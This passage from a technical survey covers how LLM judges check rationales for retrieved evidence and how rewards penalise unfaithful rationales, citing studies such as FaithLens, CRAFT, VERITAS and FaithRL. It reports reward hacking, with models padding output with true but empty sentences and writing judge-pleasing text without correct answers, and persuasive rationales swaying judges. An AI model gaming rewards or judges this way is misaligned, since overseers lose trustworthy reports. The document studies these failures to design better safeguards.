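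Three filters then reduced the data from about 52,000 examples to 28,000. The first removed examples with a wrong verdict. The second kept an explanation only if it made the correct label more probable for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model to be trained. The third kept an example only if showing it to that model helped with at least half of a varied set of other cases, which kept easy or similar examples from filling the data.

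After training Llama on this data, Si and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning. Each output could earn up to three points: one for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led a copy of Llama without this training to the correct verdict.

FaithLens reached an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 86.4 over 12 tasks. The average was 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 80.7 for MiniCheck, 75.6 for the older detector AlignScore and 56.3 for Llama before training. 1,200 checks cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The F1 scores aren't comparable with the 79.5% above because Si and colleagues used a different measure, an extra dataset and a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact. In the original version, 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled.

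The point for explanations mainly improved the explanations. Without it, macro-F1 fell only to 85.7, but GPT-4.1's average score for the explanations fell from 90.4 to 84.7. GPT-4.1 rated only explanations that accompanied a correct verdict, scoring them for readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

A false explanation can still earn its point. For example, a checker might answer the false claim "This clause limits liability to $1 million" with "The clause covers only fire insurance, so it does not limit liability." That explanation would probably lead the untrained Llama to correctly reject the claim, even if the clause doesn't mention fire. Since a checker's explanation can be fabricated just as a selection rationale can, a reviewer should also ask for the supporting words from the chunk.

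### How a rationale can sway its judge

The checker has to read the rationale, so a persuasive one may change the checker's verdict. The evidence for this comes from answers, images and summaries, so it applies to selection rationales only by analogy.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues took a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions and had GPT-4o write one rationale for and one against each answer. People gave 3,000 ratings of the answers' plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5, and 17 language models gave another 13,600.

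A supporting rationale raised people's ratings of wrong answers by about 0.45 points and the models' ratings of them by 0.8 to 1.0. It also lowered people's ratings of right answers by 0.26 to 0.44, perhaps because arguing for something obvious made it seem doubtful.

Showing both rationales nearly removed the effect on people's ratings of wrong answers, but it lowered their ratings of right answers by about 0.7. The ratings without rationales came from an earlier study, so differences between the groups of raters may have contributed to these results. The questions had no source document, and one model wrote all the rationales.

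A plausible rationale can mislead a judge even when the judge has the source to check it against. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question and an answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when the answers came with no explanation, but only 29.7% when they came with a plausible one. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect. Empty explanations did not, so the judges seem to have responded to specific support for the answer.

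Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hid most of the damage, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers.

### Judges that follow irrelevant labels

A judge can also respond to labels unrelated to the text. In May 2026, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple's *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested this with 1,000 summaries, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. The judges chose the better of two summaries and explained why. In most experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither should have won.

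The judges saw the pairs without labels, with labels naming a language model or an older program as the author, with those labels swapped, or with an uninformative badge. In another condition, they judged the pairs with swapped labels and then again after the researchers corrected the labels. Tapwal and colleagues use "faithful" in the causal sense, to describe an explanation that reflects the evidence that determined the verdict.

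The researchers compared three procedures. In the first, each judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the researchers told each judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, each judge wrote notes with quotations on each criterion, then scored the summaries using only those notes. The table gives the range across the five judges. The last column shows how far verdicts moved toward a summary after the researchers padded it with redundant text.

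| Procedure | Ties without labels | Verdicts changed after correction | Shift toward padded summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict and explanation | About 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
| Criteria | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

Listing criteria made the judges more vulnerable to padding, and a more confident tone had a similar effect. Recording evidence first worked much better. Ties probably don't explain the improvement, because judges given the list of criteria also called many ties but still changed most of their verdicts.

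The explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large is hard to accept because, by Tapwal and colleagues' formula, it means the vectors of the two explanations pointed in largely opposite directions, which would be unusual for two texts on the same subject.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only pairs of summaries, reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and did not measure the overhead of the longer procedure. They also note that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation, since a judge could repeat the same wrong verdict every time. Still, hiding irrelevant details has little downside. A checker doesn't need to see a chunk's rank, the name of the model that selected it or a "high confidence" badge.

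The wording of the question also matters. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges read explanations of why a request had been denied. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly when asked whether the reasons were correct, and these ratings barely separated good explanations from bad. The best judge separated them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97) when asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, though the weakest reached only 0.67.

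A similarly concrete question to ask about a chunk would be "Using only this text, could a reader tell whether the contract caps liability?" That should work better than asking whether the rationale is convincing, although none of these studies tested it.

### Judging the chunk before showing the rationale

If rationales can sway a judge, the obvious precaution is to have it judge relevance from the question and chunk alone. The best argument against this is in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), which tested how judges marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, with and without the answering model's reasoning.

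Showing the reasoning to a weak judge, Qwen3-8B, raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from about 50% to 86%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 29% to 8%, apparently because the reasoning exposed some of the errors. But Claude also rejected 44% of correct answers, up from 9%. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

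A rationale can also reveal relevance that a judge would otherwise miss, for example by showing where the contract defines a term such as "the Maximum Obligation".

The best compromise is for the judge to first read only the question and the chunk, record a verdict and copy out the words that verdict is based on. It then reads the rationale and may change its verdict only by citing words in the document that it had missed. This follows the evidence-first procedure that worked for Tapwal and colleagues, but it is untested for evidence selection.

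Cai and colleagues tried a related method, having judges answer the question themselves before judging the given answer. On average, this increased the rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to showing the explanation alone, and an instruction to judge conservatively increased it by 25%. But the effects varied, and the conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 points while lowering another's by one point.

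Hiding the rationale doesn't help a judge that is already too lenient, as Llama-3.1-8B was in the experiment by Saha and colleagues. The first judgment also adds a model call for every chunk.

### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a system writes 1,000 rationales, of which 150 are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false ones but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. The checker flags 120 false rationales and 85 true ones, 205 in all. It passes the other 795, of which 30 are false.

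Checking lowers the false share from 15% of all rationales to 3.8% of those that pass. But 41% of the flags are mistakes, so a system that drops every flagged chunk will lose some good evidence.

The table compares this checker with two others that have the average error rates Hobbs and Hinson measured. The last row uses the invented error rates again, but with only 20 false rationales in 1,000.

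| Error rates | False rationales | Flagged | False among flagged | Passed | False among passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented | 150 | 205 | 120 (59%) | 795 | 30 (3.8%) |
| GauntletScore | 150 | 270 | 116 (43%) | 730 | 34 (4.7%) |
| Model A | 150 | 193 | 100 (52%) | 807 | 50 (6.2%) |
| Invented | 20 | 114 | 16 (14%) | 886 | 4 (0.5%) |

In the last row, six out of seven flags are mistakes, although the checker is no worse than before. A reviewer who saw only the flags might think the checker was useless and start to ignore it. A developer therefore needs to estimate how often the system writes false rationales before deciding what a flag should trigger.

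Reviewers should also read some of the rationales that pass. For the first row, a random sample of 100 passing rationales would contain about four false ones on average. These are likely to be subtler than the ones the checker caught and would make useful test cases for the next version.

Developers can adjust the threshold in some checkers. The detector by Hu and colleagues flags an answer if more than a set share of its parts look suspect, so at a threshold of zero, one suspect part is enough. At 40%, the detector passed every correct answer, but its precision fell to 73%. A legal system might accept more false alarms than a general search tool, because a missed error could do its users more harm.

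### After a flag

The right response to a flag depends on whether the chunk is relevant, which is another reason to judge relevance separately.

| Response | When it fits | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the chunk | The chunk is irrelevant | Loses good evidence if the relevance check is wrong |
| Rewrite the rationale | The chunk is relevant but the rationale is false | Adds a model call and another check |
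| Search again | No relevant chunk remains | Adds delay and may return the same chunk |
| Decline to answer | Further searches find nothing useful | Leaves the user without an answer that the document may contain |

Rewriting a flagged rationale removes the flag but leaves the irrelevant passage in the prompt, and it makes the selection error harder to see in the log. Suppose the checker flags "This clause limits liability to $1 million", and the system replaces it with "This clause requires insurance of at least $1 million." The new rationale is true and passes, but the answering model still receives the insurance clause and may still tell the user that liability is limited to $1 million.

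A false rationale can also get past the checker through repeated rewriting. A model that has to justify an irrelevant chunk may write a new false link each time. If the checker misses 20% of false rationales and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three false versions passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The system should therefore limit the number of rewrites and allow the model to reply that the chunk is irrelevant.

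Even if a replacement rationale is true, it can't be the reason for the original choice, because the system wrote it afterwards. An accurate log would keep the flagged rationale and mark the new one as a later description of the chunk.

Measuring whether a repair worked is also difficult. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers in which people had marked errors, so the repair step never received them. The automatic judges that assessed the repaired answers often disagreed with one another. A developer who reports only how many flagged rationales pass after rewriting would leave out the missed cases and the irrelevant chunks still in use.

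A new search should change whatever led to the bad chunk. If the instruction was "Caps are stated in the insurance section", running it again will return the same insurance clause. The system could instead search for "shall not exceed" or look in the sections on damages and indemnity.

If the search still finds nothing, the system can accurately say "I found no clause that caps liability." It should say "The contract has no liability cap" only after checking the whole contract.

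## Penalising inconsistent rationales in training

A developer can also run a checker during training and lower the model's reward when it writes a false rationale. Saxena and colleagues propose such a penalty in their warning about rationale fabrication, but they don't say how large it should be or how to compute it.

Since October 2025, other researchers have tested several rewards of this kind. Most of them trained models to reason over already retrieved passages, and none rewarded a model for truthfully explaining why it selected a chunk, so their results are indirect evidence about selection rationales.

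### Penalty, bonus or no reward

A reward function can use a checker's verdict in three ways. It can subtract a penalty when the checker flags a rationale, add a bonus when the rationale passes, or give a flagged output zero reward.

In this example with invented numbers, a correct answer with a true rationale earns 1 point before the check. One with a false rationale earns 0.3 points more on average, perhaps because a judge scores its writing higher. The checker flags 80% of false rationales and 10% of true ones. The table shows the average rewards when the penalty and the bonus are both 0.5.

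| Form of reward | True rationale | False rationale | Lead of the true one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract 0.5 if flagged | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Add 0.5 if it passes | 1.45 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| No reward if flagged | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The penalty and the bonus have the same effect here because every output contains exactly one rationale. When the model can choose how much to write, a bonus for each supported claim encourages it to pad its output, whereas a penalty for each flagged claim encourages it to make few claims or none.

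Withholding the whole reward deters false rationales much more strongly, but a good output that is wrongly flagged then earns nothing. It can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, in which the model writes several outputs for each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If every output in a group fails the check, they all score zero, so none is above average and training has none to reinforce.

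METEORA's DPO has no reward during training, so the developers would have to penalise inconsistent rationales when they label the preference pairs. The penalty would affect training only where it changed which rationale in a pair was preferred.

### How large the penalty must be

Let d be the share of false rationales that the checker catches, f the share of true ones it wrongly flags, and λ the penalty for a flag. If a true rationale would earn T without the check and a false one T + g, the true one earns more on average when:

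T − λf > T + g − λd

which simplifies to:

λ(d − f) > g

With d at 0.8, f at 0.1 and g at 0.3, λ must exceed 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If the checker flags true and false rationales equally often, d − f is zero and no penalty is large enough.

The catch rate is an average, and some false rationales are much harder to catch than others. Suppose the checker catches only 30% of partly true ones, such as "The required insurance is the liability cap." The penalty must then exceed 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 to discourage these. With a penalty of 0.5, training would discourage crude falsehoods but still reward subtle ones, so the catch rate would fall during training. A developer should therefore measure d again on rationales from the trained model.

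### CRAFT: rewarding each part of the reasoning

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, tested a training method called CRAFT on questions that require facts from several documents. One example asks about the average income in the home country of a television show's creator. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, $59,039, but its reasoning confused the American producer Aaron Spelling with someone else and concluded that the creator was English. It still used the American income figure. A reward based only on the answer would have given this output the full score.

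CRAFT requires the model to write four parts in order: a plan that splits up the question, a list of the documents it will rely on, reasoning that cites those documents, and an answer. Each output can earn up to four points.

| Reward | What earns it | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | All four parts are present and in order | 0 or 1 |
| Citation | The listed documents match those marked as evidence in the dataset | 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a partial one, otherwise 0 |
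| Answer | The answer matches an accepted one | 0 or 1 |
| Judge | A language model's four checks | 0 to 1 |

The judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only listed documents, whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and whether the cited documents support the claims in the reasoning. The judge reward is the average of the four verdicts.

Only the last of these, the grounding check, compares the reasoning with the retrieved text. An output that fails only this check still receives 0.75 of the judge reward, so the penalty for an unsupported claim is just 0.25 points. Liu and colleagues had people label 500 outputs, and these labels show the check's error rates. The judge caught 83 of the 108 outputs with unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 392. The deterrence formula therefore gives 0.25 × (0.769 − 0.043), or about 0.18. A false claim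 that raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 18 percentage points would still increase the expected reward, unless it also failed another check.

Suppose the model lists the insurance clause, reasons that "This clause limits liability to $1 million", and answers "$1 million". The answer follows from the reasoning, so the output could pass every check except grounding. But it would earn nothing for its citation or its answer, because neither matches the human labels in the training data. It would score 1.75 out of 4, with most of the loss coming from those two rewards.

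### What the judge reward added

The results follow the same pattern. In the table, exact match is the percentage of answers that match an accepted one. Faithfulness is the percentage of outputs that the judge found consistent overall, both internally and with the documents. Liu and colleagues state that this score does not measure whether the reasoning caused the answer.

| Dataset | Measure | Before training | Trained without the judge reward | Trained with it |
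| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | Exact match | 35.83 | 51.53 | 53.13 |
| MuSiQue | Faithfulness | 58.47 | 81.96 | 83.87 |
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 56.47 | 62.49 | 64.06 |
| HotpotQA | Faithfulness | 83.30 | 94.81 | 96.31 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Exact match | 57.87 | 76.47 | 78.23 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Faithfulness | 76.92 | 94.67 | 96.79 |

Training raised both measures considerably, but most of the gain came from the rewards for format, citation and answer. Liu and colleagues also tried three versions of the format with some parts removed. Across all four formats and three datasets, the judge reward added an average of 1.89 points of faithfulness and 1.75 points of exact match. It also made training 22.6% slower.

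Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied the judge reward in training and also scored the trained models. This matters less for the large gains, because the run without the judge reward couldn't have learned to match the judge's scoring. But the extra two points from the judge reward could partly come from the model learning to do so.

The human labels support the judge's accuracy. Two annotators applied the same four checks to 500 outputs, and the judge agreed with their labels 93.0% of the time on average. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.78. But all the outputs came from the fully trained 7B model on MuSiQue, so the human labels can't show how much the model had improved. According to those labels, 21.6% of these outputs still contained unsupported claims.

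The model was also much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On MultiHopRAG, a collection of news articles it had not seen in training, faithfulness rose from 19.02% to 48.73%, but the judge still rejected more than half of the outputs.

### Consistent outputs with no right answers

The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, failed almost completely with the four-part format. Its exact match was 0.00% on MuSiQue, 0.44% on HotpotQA and 1.35% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When Liu and colleagues trained it to write only an answer, it reached 23.87%, 36.70% and 36.65%.

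Two of the simpler formats left out the plan, and one of them also left out the list of documents. With each format, the small model got no exact matches on any dataset, but the judge rated 84% to 92% of its outputs as faithful. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers was below 8% in every case, so near misses don't explain the gap. The model had learned to write consistent text without learning to answer the question. Liu and colleagues don't print these outputs, so it is unclear what the judge was approving.

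A developer who tracked only the consistency score would have considered this training a success. The same could happen with selection rationales if a model learned to describe every chunk accurately but still chose chunks badly.

### Small rewards in a search agent

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied similar rewards to the search agent Search-R1. Their method, VERITAS, distinguishes three kinds of faithfulness. Think-search faithfulness requires each search to follow from the thought before it. Information-think faithfulness requires the agent's next thought to properly use the retrieved text. Think-answer faithfulness requires the last thought to support the answer.

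Information-think faithfulness is the closest to factual consistency, although an agent can also fail it by ignoring the documents. Zhou and colleagues gave it a reward weight of 0.05, compared with 0.02 for think-answer faithfulness and 1 for a correct answer. They did not reward think-search faithfulness because existing agents already scored well on it.

The table shows averages over seven datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the agents use Qwen2.5-7B.

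| Training | Exact match | Information-think | Think-answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Outcome and format rewards | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| VERITAS, information-think reward | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| VERITAS, both faithfulness rewards | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The second row shows a side effect of rewarding correct formatting. The answers improved slightly, but the agent often began its next search without discussing what it had just retrieved.

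Under the deterrence formula, a weight of 0.05 is a very weak deterrent. Even with a perfect checker, a single false thought would increase the expected reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. But Zhou and colleagues found that weights above 0.05 reduced performance, so they had little room to increase the penalty.

They also began phasing in the faithfulness rewards only on the second pass through the training data. When they applied the information-think reward from the start, information-think faithfulness reached 0.766 but exact match was only 0.433. They call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

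That diagnosis is questionable. An exact match score of 0.433 is no worse than with the outcome reward alone. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the early reward raised information-think faithfulness from 0.349 to 0.595, while the delayed reward raised it only to 0.354. A developer who needs trustworthy explanations might prefer the early reward and accept slightly fewer correct answers.

It is hard to know whether the extra faithfulness was real, because Zhou and colleagues used the same reward model, a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for both training and evaluation. The reward model agreed with one author's labels on 91 of 100 examples, which is encouraging, but this doesn't test it on outputs from an agent optimized against it throughout training.

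### Scoring every sentence

A penalty for the whole output doesn't show the model which sentence was wrong. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore scored each sentence of a model's reasoning separately in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. Their method, FaithRL, uses the consistency model HHEM-2.1 to give each sentence +1 if the source text supports it and −1 if not.

These scores count only when the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1, including the true ones. For a selection rationale, this would penalise an accurate description of a clause because a later step went wrong.

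When each sentence is scored separately, training applies the score only to the words of that sentence, so points earned elsewhere in the output don't offset the penalty for a false sentence that the checker catches. The main remaining risk is that the checker misses a false sentence, which then earns +1 if the answer is correct.

Nie and colleagues also used the checker to generate better training examples. When the checker flagged a sentence, the software cut the reasoning just before it and had the model write the rest again. Training could then compare two outputs with the same beginning.

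The table gives averages over five datasets. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that the context supports, according to a separate judge, Qwen3-32B. The second is their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | FaithRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2, 44.9 | 77.3, 38.7 | 79.8, 62.3 |
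| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3, 60.2 | 80.0, 63.7 | 83.5, 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1, 69.3 | 81.8, 69.9 | 91.5, 73.7 |

FaithRL improved both measures for all three models. Because a different model did the scoring, this is better evidence than a score from the checker used in training.

The reasoning improved too. On news questions that the 1.5B model answered correctly, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. With the outcome reward alone, the model's answers became more faithful during training but its reasoning became less so. Khan and Bhuyan likewise found no clear improvement in search agents' citations after training on outcome rewards.

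Most of the gain in faithful answers depended on the resampling step. Without it, the 1.5B model reached only 67.2%, one point above its score before training. A developer who copied the +1 and −1 sentence rewards but left out the resampling might see little benefit.

The choice of checker also mattered. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B, a general language model, the share of faithful answers fell to 76.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and 83.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Both shares were lower than before training, so training with a poor checker can make a model less faithful.

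### True sentences that add nothing

The models also learned to exploit the sentence rewards by writing sentences that were true but did not advance the reasoning, because each one earned a point. With the insurance clause, a model could write "The clause concerns insurance", then "Insurance is the subject of the clause", and receive +1 each time.

Nie and colleagues partly closed this loophole with an information-gain penalty. The software compares each new sentence with the earlier sentence it most resembles. If their similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 points for each time the model has returned to that earlier sentence, so the first repetition scores 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth 0.

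Removing this penalty lowered the 1.5B model's average faithfulness from 79.8% to 77.9% and its F1 score from 62.3 to 61.1. Removing a separate penalty for repeated phrases had a larger effect, lowering faithfulness to 74.1% and F1 to 54.7.

The information-gain penalty detects only repetition. "The clause has one sentence" and "The clause mentions each party" are both true and fairly different, so they would probably earn full points, but neither explains why the clause is relevant. For a selection rationale, a better test of information would be whether each sentence helps someone decide if the chunk answers the question.

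### A weaker test: no contradiction

Some rewards require only that the text does not contradict a claim. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer from memory. They retrieved web pages only to check the answers. An output earned 1 if the checker found no contradiction with the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. This reward is all-or-nothing, like a rule that withholds everything when a check fails.

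When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies after this training, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the lost claims were wrong. On questions with short answers, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model learned to abstain. Its average score on ten tests of general ability rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.2.

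The same reward could fail badly for selection rationales. The rationale "The required insurance is the liability cap" would earn the full reward, since nothing in the insurance clause contradicts it. The catch rate d in the deterrence formula is close to zero for such claims, so even a very large penalty wouldn't deter them.

Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each training question and dropped questions with fewer than three, so there was a good chance that one of the pages would contradict a false claim. A single chunk of a contract is less likely to contradict one because it leaves most things unmentioned.

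A safer reward would require the chunk, read with any definitions it refers to, to support every claim that the rationale makes about it.

### Rewards for leaving evidence out

A selector also has to reject bad passages. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for this. Its benchmark, SelectBench, mixes useful evidence with false summaries, outdated facts and planted instructions. The model earns +1 for a correct, complete answer that uses none of the bad material, −1 if it uses any, and 0 for most other failures, including an unnecessary refusal.

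The reward had little effect on Qwen3.5-4B. Before training, the model succeeded on 22.46% of the 325 test questions. This rose to 25.54% when fixed rules computed the reward and to 26.46% when a judge did. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model followed planted instructions slightly more often after training, but that change wasn't significant either.

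Checking only the final answers would have missed most of the failures. The original model answered 84.92% of the questions correctly, but 203 of its 276 correct answers came with forbidden material. After training with the judge, 196 of 282 correct answers did. The measure is strict because it also counts forbidden phrases that the model mentions in its reasoning, unless a word such as "not" or "false" appears nearby.

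The reward also favoured refusing to answer. At the original model's rates, an attempt scored about 0.22 − 0.73 = −0.5 points on average, while a refusal scored 0. Yet the trained models refused only about 1% of answerable questions. The training may have been too short or too mild for the model to learn to refuse more often, in which case it was also a weak test of whether the penalty works.

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to either quote supporting evidence or refuse by declaring the evidence insufficient. They removed the supporting passages from half of the training examples and replaced them with other passages, many of which a retriever had ranked highly. Output in the right format earned 0.5 points, and correctly deciding whether to answer earned 1 more point. The model could earn further points, for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer,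 only when it correctly chose to answer.

These point values determine how sure the model should be before it answers. If a good quotation and answer are worth c points, answering has a higher expected score than declining when the probability that the evidence is sufficient exceeds 1 / (2 + c), which is one in three when c is 1. A legal retrieval system might need a higher threshold, which its developer could set by awarding more points for correctly declining.

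The table compares GRACE with two earlier training methods. It shows the percentage of answerable questions that each model answered correctly and the percentage of unanswerable ones that it declined. All four rows use Qwen3-4B.

| Training | QASPER, answered | QASPER, declined | HotpotQA, answered | HotpotQA, declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |
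| ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| TrustAlign | 36.8 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |

ARENA's reward doesn't account for missing evidence, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that models trained with it fabricate answers because this earns a higher reward. TrustAlign, by contrast, declines to answer nearly all HotpotQA questions. GRACE balances answering and declining better, though it lost 4.6 points on answerable QASPER questions, and Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

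A prompt can undo this restraint without any training. When Zhao and colleagues prompted DeepSeek with a method that assumes the evidence is sufficient, it declined only 1% of unanswerable HotpotQA questions, down from 76%. A prompt that asks why a chunk answers the question makes the same assumption.

### Rewarding the choice of document

*SEEDS* (2026) comes closer to evidence selection by rewarding a search agent for the documents it chooses to open after seeing short previews. For one of its datasets, a document counts as good if it contains the correct answer. This label could be wrong for a contract. If the liability cap is $1 million and appears in another clause, the insurance clause would still count as good because it contains the same figure. The reward also depends only on the choice, so a false reason for opening the right document would not be penalised.

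Other researchers reward an agent for relying on what it retrieves. This targets causal faithfulness, but an agent can rely on irrelevant text. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) warns that encouraging a model to respond to any retrieved content can strengthen its dependence on unhelpful evidence. *Search-G1* (2026) adds that rewarding reliance alone can favor unnecessary searches. A reward for reliance would therefore need a relevance test as well as a consistency check.

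### The price in accuracy and detail

The experiments give little evidence that training a model to avoid false statements makes it answer fewer questions correctly when the reward is modest. The cleanest comparison is in CRAFT, where adding the judge reward to the 7B model raised exact match in all twelve cases. VERITAS and FaithRL also improved the answers, and the binary reward did not reduce general ability.

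VERITAS performed worse when training put more weight on consistent rationales, and CRAFT's 0.5B model was so small that it could barely answer at all when it also had to write a plan and reasoning. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might have more spare capacity.

The objection that a penalty teaches vagueness is harder to dismiss. A model can write "This clause may be relevant to financial risk" about almost any clause in a contract, and a consistency checker would find nothing to flag. The empty sentences in FaithRL are one example of this vagueness. In another, Chen, Asai and colleagues saw their models drift toward short, uninformative answers when the training did too little to keep them close to the original model. Tripling the strength of that constraint solved the problem. When they instead rewarded the percentage of claims without a contradiction, the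 model wrote true statements that were less relevant to the question.

A larger penalty λ strengthens the incentive to be vague, because the checker is more likely to wrongly flag a specific rationale. Suppose it wrongly flags 15% of true, specific rationales but only 2% of vague ones, and the developer adds a bonus of 0.1 points for being specific. Specific rationales then earn more only if λ × 0.13 is less than 0.1, so λ must stay below about 0.77. To deter false rationales as in the earlier example, λ must also exceed 0.3 / (0.8 − 0.15), or about 0.46. Without the bonus, no value of λ would meet both conditions.

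One way to measure specificity would be to show a second model the rationale with several chunks from the same contract and ask which chunk the rationale describes. "This clause requires insurance of at least $1 million" would identify one clause, while "This clause may be relevant to financial risk" could describe many. None of these studies tested a reward based on this measure. Such a reward would also need the consistency check, since the false rationale "This clause limits liability to $1 million" might identify the insurance clause just as well.

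Some vagueness is desirable in the instructions that METEORA's generator writes. During training, a developer could check the instructions against the whole contract and penalise those that state something false. Because the generator has no access to the contract, its best way to avoid the penalty would be to write instructions that do not assume an answer to the question.
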